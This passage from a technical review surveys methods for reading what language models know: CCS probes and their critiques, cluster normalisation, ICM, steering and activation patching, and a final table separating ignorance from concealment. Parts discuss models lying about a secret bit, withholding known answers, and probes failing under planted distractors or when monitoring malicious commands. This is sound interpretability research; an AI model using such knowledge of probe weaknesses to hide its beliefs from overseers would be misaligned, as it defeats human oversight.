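The probe is a logistic regression on the normalised activations, with weights θ and a constant b. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the θ and b that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

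consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

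If a probe gives the two texts in a pair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, they add up to 1.1. That is 0.1 too high, so the consistency loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The confidence loss squares the smaller probability, 0.2, and adds another 0.04. It penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. The confidence loss would not work alone, because a probe could minimise it by classifying every text as false.

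To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For 0.9 and 0.2 the result is 0.85, which should mean yes. But the last two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite verdicts, so a probe that gets everything backwards can have the same loss as one that gets everything right. Training therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires labels.

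They also describe a way to tell which side of the probe is the true one without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever side the joined statement falls on is the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate joined statements.

### Results on the models of 2022

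Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, choosing the topic of a text, completing a story and answering questions about a passage. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. "Calibrated prompting" here means asking the model and moving its decision threshold until its answers split evenly between the two options.

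| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

More than half of the four-point average gain comes from T5. CCS also used labels to choose which end of its probe to count as "true", which helps most when the probe is close to guessing. But CCS was less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it had not learned only features specific to that task.

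The experiment that most directly tested the method's purpose began the prompt with a list of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer falsely, even if it represents the right answer internally. The list did not affect most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

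This evidence is weaker than it looks. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a list of *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the model may have been reacting to an odd prompt rather than imitating falsehoods. UnifiedQA also has two parts, an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the reply, and CCS kept its accuracy only on the encoder's activations. On the decoder's activations, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

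A test on DeBERTa is better evidence that CCS finds something the outputs don't show. DeBERTa learned by filling in masked words. The researchers gave it reviews with nothing masked and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so its output at the last token should have had little to do with the answer. A score built from those outputs was right 71.6% of the time, and CCS was right 93.7% of the time. But CCS found whether a review was positive, and calling that the model's knowledge of what is true requires a further inference.

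### Why any yes-or-no feature passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked that step. Their first theorem concerns any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to every question q. It could be the right answer, or whether the question contains the letter k. Define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The probe's final answer to each question is h(q). Its consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))², which is also 0 because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. A probe for the letter k therefore has a CCS loss of 0, just like a probe for the truth.

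The theorem follows easily from the form of the loss, which scores each question separately and adds up the results. Negation requires every question to have one answer, but it doesn't determine which answer or connect the answers to different questions. For 20 questions there are 2²⁰ ways of answering yes or no, a little over a million, and every one has a loss of zero.

The second theorem extends this to probes that aren't certain. Let p be any probe, f(q) its verdict on each question, and g(q) any other set of verdicts. Define a new probe

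p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a.

Wherever the old probe's verdict differs from the wanted one, the new probe replaces each probability p with 1 − p, and it leaves the other probabilities unchanged. It gives the verdicts g and has the same loss as the old probe. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum still differs from 1 by 0.1.

The theorem holds only with a small change to the loss. In the original version, this flip lowers the confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01, because the formula rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which is 0.01 both before and after the flip.

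Neither theorem shows that CCS learns such probes in practice, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A CCS probe can only draw a straight boundary through the activations, which may rule out most of the million sets of answers, although a probe with enough weights can fit almost any labels in its training data. But a probe for an arbitrary set of answers would fail on new questions, and CCS did well on them, so training evidently produces some low-loss probes more often than others. The theorems show that the logic of negation doesn't cause this, so only experiments can establish whether training usually produces a probe that tracks truth.

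### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 CCS probes for each, changing only the random starting weights. They compared CCS with two standard methods applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and *k-means* sorts them into two groups.

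They first took film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two possible answers, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All three methods had classified the sentiment of the unaltered reviews well, but their accuracy now fell to 50%. PCA and k-means had learned to separate the prompts by the added word, as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still recover the sentiment.

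The cause isn't obvious, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, and anything they share should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models also represent combinations of features. To use invented numbers, the difference between "positive" and "negative" along some direction might then be 12 when "Banana" follows and 8 when "Shed" does. Normalisation subtracts the overall average, 10, which leaves +2 for every pair ending in "Banana" and −2 for every pair ending in "Shed". A probe along that direction can therefore meet CCS's requirements for confidence and consistency.

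Ending prompts in "Banana" is artificial, so the next experiment used a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, so the result does not show that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes.

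In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her naming the topics of other texts. She named them correctly unless the topic was a company, which she refused to say because she opposed capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on all other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

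The effects vary between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, was largely unaffected by the random words. Alice's opinion affected it only when she repeated it several times, and it was accurate about companies regardless of what she thought of them. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on newer models and generally found weaker effects, and they could not reproduce the company result on any of the three models they tried.

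Another test, with no planted distraction, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsupervised probes were noticeably more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and beware of myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction shouldn't matter if the probes read what the model knows. That is too strict, since the instruction may also change what the model computes. But researchers still have to choose a prompt without using labels, and CCS doesn't help with that choice.

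Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two unrelated methods would. For example, two unrelated methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions. In the original experiments, PCA had averaged 70.1%, just below CCS's 71.2%. They conclude that the consistency condition contributes little, because PCA gets similar results without it.

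Laurito and colleagues' algebra suggests a slightly different reading. Let a and b be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so

variance of (a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab],

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore rewards much the same thing as CCS without mentioning logic. Either way, the two methods tend to find whichever contrast is largest in the activations, and truth is only sometimes the largest.

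### Removing the distractions

If another feature stands out more than truth, a researcher can try to remove that feature first. Laurito and colleagues do this with *cluster normalisation*. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which keeps what the texts share, such as the word "Banana", and should cancel what distinguishes them, including truth. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, and they normalise each group separately. In the invented example, the average difference is 12 among the bananas and 8 among the sheds, so subtracting each group's average leaves only truth for a probe to find.

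| Mistral-7B, film reviews | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

These are large improvements for CCS, and the method doesn't require labels or knowledge of what the distraction is. It does assume that the distraction splits the data into groups and that truth doesn't. If one group contained only questions whose answer was yes, subtracting that group's averages would also remove the information about truth.

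Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of prompt wording. On another set of true and false claims, PCA scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with one that asked for literal and careful answers, with or without normalisation. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it represents a simulated character as knowing. The method makes CCS more accurate, but it doesn't strengthen the claim that CCS finds knowledge, which Farquhar and colleagues had challenged.

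*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) assumes that competing features exist and tries to list them. It recasts CCS as a calculation that returns perpendicular directions, each with a score for how well it satisfies the contrast. Researchers can then see that several yes-or-no features are present and deal with them, whereas ordinary CCS would pick one without showing that there were others.

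Someone still has to decide which direction represents truth. Collin Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features in a model would look like truth, so people could check each one and identify the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly as coherent as knowledge would be. Nobody has counted the truth-like features, so the disagreement is unresolved. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, adding more logical constraints to the loss may not help, because the beliefs of a consistent character would satisfy them too.

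### Labels that predict one another

The theorems rely on the fact that CCS judges each question in isolation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, connect the questions. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a labelled dataset the score

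U = α × (sum of log P(label | its question and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the model's output probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum that both carry the label "True". The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U goes up, and sometimes when U goes down, though less and less often as the search continues. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

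| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct in the first two tasks and were single human judgments in the last. ICM performs nearly as well as the correct labels and better than the human ones. It also performs much better than CCS, but the comparison is uneven because ICM adjusts the whole model, while CCS fits only a linear probe.

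This matters when people are poor judges, as in another task where the model had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 79.7% and training on correct labels reached 80.5%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained on production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

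Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their response to Farquhar and colleagues, and it addresses the theorems well. A random set of answers has a perfect CCS loss, but no model could predict one random answer from the rest, so ICM would score it badly. ICM also provides a way to identify which group of answers is true, because its labels are ordinary words. The model should find it easier to continue examples in which correct sums are labeled "True" than examples in which they are labeled "False".

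Mutual predictability is a much poorer answer to the experiments, because it excludes features with no pattern, and the features in the experiments had very strong patterns. Labels that are "True" after every banana and "False" after every shed are extremely easy to predict. So are the opinions of a character with a simple rule, such as never saying "company". ICM also works entirely from output probabilities, so it looks for the most coherent set of things the model could say and gives up on finding what the model knows apart from what it says.

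One of Wen and colleagues' controls suggests that ICM's labels reflect something about the particular model. They added random errors to the correct labels until these were exactly as inaccurate as ICM's. The model did clearly worse when given these labels as worked examples than when given ICM's. The mistakes in ICM's labels therefore aren't random, and probably follow the model's own idea of what counts as correct. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone that ICM finds what the model thinks, but it doesn't show whether that idea is the model's view of the truth or its view of what a typical author would write.

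ICM also fails when the correct labels follow an arbitrary rule that the model has no reason to apply. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The check for contradictions matters more on some tasks than on others. Removing it made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on the task of comparing replies, the search then nearly always gave every example the same label. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods that need less compute on the same datasets. One was *bootstrapping*, in which a model labels some examples, uses them as worked examples to label the data again, and repeats. Its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce.

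### What a guarantee would need

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one after another. In their example, they ask a model which sauce people use on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise for burgers alone (0.35 against 0.3), but mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair.

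Coherence measured this way is also a measure of simplicity, since a likely set of answers takes fewer bits to write down. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a researcher has N correct labels, and chooses answers that balance agreement with those labels against coherence, then with high probability the accuracy over all the questions is at least about

1 − √(4B / N),

leaving out some small terms, where B is the number of bits the model needs to describe the *correct* answers. If the truth is unsurprising to the model, B is small and the guarantee is strong.

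The theorem concerns accuracy, not the model's beliefs, and its guarantee disappears without labels, because N is then zero. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the search would succeed without them. B is also small only if the correct answers resemble what the model learned to expect from its training text. If most of that text is wrong about a question, a popular misconception may be more coherent than the correct answer.

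The usual tests may make all of these methods look better than they are. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the standard datasets have equal numbers of true and false cases, questions the model can answer, and no feature that stands out more than truth. They built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on them, though not ICM itself. They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes, which are trained with labels on a task people can check (here, which of two numbers is larger) and then applied to a harder one.

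No method worked reliably. Most lost more than ten points of accuracy when the prompt for a maths problem included a statement that someone agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods' predictions were nearly as confident for the opinions, which have no correct answer, as for the maths.

Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so normalisation should remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Yet CCS and PCA did at least as well as on balanced data. The same argument applies when every solution is correct, but in that case they did much worse, and Canavan and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. In a test closer to real monitoring, the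 methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

Their most telling dataset consists of statements checked by PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, with the two labels unrelated. Every method sorted the statements by political leaning when that was the target, and all except combinations of many PCA probes still sorted them more by politics than by accuracy when accuracy was the target. Canavan and colleagues could see this because they had both sets of labels. Someone using the same methods on claims that nobody can check would see only confident and consistent verdicts.

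## Changing activations to test whether a representation is used

A probe can read information that a model never uses, so a stricter definition of knowledge requires an internal state that both carries the fact and guides what the model does. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a model's beliefs by how they guide its behaviour, whether or not they are correct. Researchers test whether a state guides behaviour by changing activations, through steering or a related technique called patching.

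### Steering and patching

Steering replaces an activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction and α is the *dose*, which sets how far to push. With invented numbers, if h = (2, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 3, the new vector is (2, 4), and the later layers continue from there. *Ablation* instead removes whatever part of h lies along v, which here leaves (2, 0). Steering tests whether changing the information changes the output, and ablation tests whether the model can do without it.

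*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the information matters.

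Unlike a probe, patching shows that the model's later layers respond to the difference between two states, and it needs no labels. But the two states may differ in many ways, so patching is better for locating information than for identifying what it is. Steering tests one chosen direction, so it can be more specific.

### The truth interventions of 2023

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used both techniques on Llama 2 models. Their prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, patching at each of three places moved the answer towards TRUE. Activations over the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. The third place was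 the end of the statement, including its full stop, where Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stores whether the statement is true.

They then steered at that place, using directions found on one topic and tested on statements about Spanish words. Each direction was long enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one, by the probe's own measure. They scored the result as

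effect = (steered false − false) / (true − false),

where each term is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. Suppose false statements average −0.6, true ones average 0.8, and steering raises the false ones to 0.45. The effect is 1.05 / 1.4, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths.

| Source of direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
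|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

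The *mean difference* is the average activation on the true statements minus the average on the false ones. It steered the smaller model far better than the other two directions did, although all three classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

The last row casts doubt on the claim that these directions represent truth. Marks and Tegmark found that direction using text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It still had most of the effect of a truth direction in three of the four columns. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so some of the truth directions' effect may come from likelihood.

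*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) used steering to make replies more truthful. Each attention layer contains many *heads*, small units that each add their own vector. The researchers trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B using TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. Steering raised the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful replies multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment.

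Accuracy at ranking a true answer above the listed false ones rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. Steering therefore changed what Alpaca wrote more than it changed how Alpaca ranked fixed answers. On LLaMA-7B, prompting with worked examples scored 49.5%, higher than steering at 43.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction for honesty rather than truth. They gave a model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and found the direction along which its activations differed most between the two instructions. It separated new honest and dishonest examples with over 90% accuracy. When they subtracted it from the activations, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain said instead that the highest mountain was in the United States.

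Adding a fixed direction of this kind raised a 13-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%. Adding a *contrast vector* instead raised it to 54.0%. The researchers computed this vector for each input by running the model once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then taking the difference between the activations. Telling the model to be truthful did not raise the score alone.

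Zou and colleagues go too far in inferring that models often give answers they know to be false, because the standard score treats the most probable text as the model's answer. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter model to describe how truthful each answer was, its score rose from 29.9% to 59.2% with its activations unchanged. Much of the gap between what the model seemed to know and what it said therefore came from how it was asked.

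### Why the best probe may steer badly

The mean difference also steered better than a probe's own direction in Li and colleagues' experiments, scoring 42.3% on LLaMA-7B compared with 34.8% for the probe's direction. When Zou and colleagues studied how models represent the desirability of outcomes, the direction found by logistic regression classified best, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's behaviour.

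Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why this can happen. Let Δ be the mean difference, and let Σ describe how much activations vary within the true group and within the false group. They compare the directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mean difference. A smaller one reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

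In an invented example with two dimensions, true statements score one point higher than false ones on both, so Δ = (1, 1). The unrelated variance is 1 on the first dimension and 9 on the second. With λ = 0, the classifier's direction is proportional to (1, 0.11). A good classifier should give the noisy second dimension little weight, but if the later layers rely on that dimension, moving activations along the classifier's direction will hardly affect them.

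Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

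Even steering with the mean difference can fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, people and events. A probe distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Steering with the mean difference should have made the model decline more questions about invented things, but the model made up answers more often.

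*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe's direction in Gemma-2-9B into smaller features and ablated some of them. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. A truth direction can therefore mix information the model uses with information that has little effect on its answers.

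The effect of steering also varies a lot between examples, which averages hide. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting on two Gemma models, and prompting outperformed every steering method tested.

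### From a changed answer to knowledge

If a vector changes a model's wrong answer to the right one, researchers must rule out several other explanations before concluding that the model had the right answer all along.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any push of that size would change the answer | Random directions of equal size |
| The vector raises the score of an answer word | A direction built from the output weights for that word |
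| The vector makes the model more cautious or changes its style | Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals |
| The activations have left their normal range | A series of doses, starting small |
| The vector supplied the answer | The same vector on many questions, and questions about distant consequences |

The easiest control is a random direction, and truth directions often outperform it. In Li and colleagues' test, a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. But most directions have little effect on a model's output, so a random vector may disturb the model less than a truth vector of the same length. Sadeghi and Becker therefore matched directions by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

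They used this stricter match on questions about obscure facts, steering the model with a direction for "unknown". On questions that the model answered wrongly and inconsistently, this direction increased "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction. It had much less effect when the model repeated the same wrong answer.

The researchers also looked at wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least one of five other attempts. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers in the three models, and a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but the corrections seem more likely to come from small shifts between nearly tied answers than from recovering facts.

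**Output words.** A model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final activation by that token's weights. Adding the weights for YES to this activation and subtracting those for NO therefore raises the logit for YES relative to NO on every question, whatever the model knows. Galeone and colleagues found that the only directions that reduced made-up answers were those they had built this way, from words such as "Unfortunately" or "cannot". This result shows that a researcher can make a model decline to answer, but not that the model normally declines because it recognises an invented name.

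The same worry applies to work on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B four answer options and a fifth for declining to answer. Steering towards confidence made the model decline less often, and steering away made it decline more often. But they had built the steering vector by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred its answer to option 5 with cases where the preference was weak, so adding the vector might simply lower the score for "5". They found that steering worked by moving probability from option 5 to the others, which lowering that score directly would also do. Assigning a different number to the option for declining would help to show whether the vector changes the model's confidence or only the score for "5".

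Marks and Tegmark's experiment is less open to this objection, because they changed activations over the statement and not at the final token, where the model produces its answer. Any effect on the answer had to reach the final token through attention. A stronger test would be to instruct the model to write FALSE after correct statements and TRUE after incorrect ones. Adding the vector should then make FALSE more likely if it represents truth, but not if it favours the word TRUE.

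Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. On Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, truthful replies rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the main score, which multiplies the truthful and informative shares, rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. These figures imply that the share of informative replies fell from about 93% to 84%. Caution can't explain much of Alpaca's gain, because about 98% of its replies were still informative.

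Patching can put a model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose a model's activations always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1, and a patch takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and found that three common methods produce such states. Some of these states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that normally do nothing, and can produce the output the researcher predicted.

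Patching only part of an activation can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 2 for one prompt and 0 for another, and later layers ignore it. The second coordinate affects the output but is 0 for both prompts, so the activations are (2, 0) and (0, 0). If a researcher patches only the part along the diagonal from the first prompt into the second, (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The diagonal seems to carry information that the model uses, but only the first coordinate differs between the prompts, and later layers ignore it. Patching the whole activation would give (2, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

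*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) identified this illusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common it is in practice. Steering carries a similar risk, because it can push activations along a direction in which they never vary on real inputs.

Testing pushes of several sizes helps reveal the problem. A small push keeps activations close to their natural values, so an effect that appears with a small push and grows steadily is better evidence of use than one that requires a very large push. Li and colleagues moved the activations of the chosen heads by 15 to 20 standard deviations, and their main score eventually fell as the push grew. Galeone and colleagues needed a push of only 0.6% of the activation's size to stop Gemma adding unwanted formatting marks to its output, and none of 100 random directions did this.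 Researchers can also check how far the changed activations lie from normal ones, as *reward-lens* (2026) does, or steer along the curved region that natural activations occupy, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models factual questions after stating a false answer, such as New York for the capital of France. They found a state in the model's reasoning that encoded the answer it had not chosen. Adding that state to later steps shifted the model's preference towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. They counted a shift of any size, so chance would give 50%. The result suggests that models use such states when choosing an answer. But adding a state that encodes "New York" supplies that answer to the model, so the shift doesn't show that the model already believed it.

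Li and colleagues' method is stronger here. They added the same vectors for every question, and those vectors can't contain the answers to all 817 questions. The vectors could still favour a type of answer that helps on TruthfulQA, such as one that debunks a myth. But without further tuning, the vectors also raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into a search engine and from 35.7% to 40.2% on exam questions. This is modest evidence that steering can bring out information the model already has.

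Asking the model about a statement's indirect consequences would test this further. If steering makes a model treat "Chicago is in Canada" as true, the model should also change its answers about which currency shops in Chicago accept and whether someone driving there from Detroit would cross a border. Steering that only made the word TRUE more likely would not change these answers. Marks and Tegmark scored only the labels TRUE and FALSE, so their results show that the model uses the state to judge a statement, but not that it uses it to reason about anything else.

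### When steering has no effect

A failed attempt at steering is also hard to interpret. The researcher may have chosen a direction that classifies well but steers badly, made too small a change, or changed a layer past the point where the model uses the information. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or have backup components that take over when one part changes, so even ablation can miss information that the model uses.

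An intervention can also seem to have no effect because opposite effects cancel out in the average. Jayabahu's mixed probe recovered a secret bit perfectly while the model lied about it, but adding small amounts of the probe's direction to the activations did not make the model tell the truth. Steering towards "the bit is 1" should make the model more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0, so the average might hide two real effects. To check this, Jayabahu ran a version that used the correct bit to choose which way to steer. This ruled out cancellation only for the cases where the bit was 0.

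Steering may also fail because a single direction fits the information badly. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that this happens for some behaviours. The information can also overlap with activity the model needs for other purposes. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, the effect of steering did not correlate with the probe's confidence (−0.002), but erasing the information the probe read lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. About 88% of the signal overlapped with activity the model needed for the task, so steering would have disturbed that activity too.

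A null result is more informative if another change at the same site does affect the output. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) first used transplanted activations to confirm that a site influenced a model's answers, then steered the model at that site. The effect grew steadily with steering strength but stayed too small to correct the model's behaviour. Without the transplants, a researcher might have concluded that the model hardly used that site.

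## Telling concealed knowledge from missing knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, may lack the right answer, or it may have it and not give it. *Concealment* means giving a wrong answer, or none, when another test shows that the model has the right one.

| Case | Why the model replies "Sydney" | What other tests would find |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It has no useful information and guesses | Replies vary, and no method favours Canberra |
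| Honest error | It represents Sydney as the capital | Most methods favour Sydney |
| Role-play | The user asked it to play someone who is bad at geography | It answers "Canberra" once the game is over |
| Concealment | Training or instructions make it withhold the capital | Some method finds Canberra, but direct questions don't |

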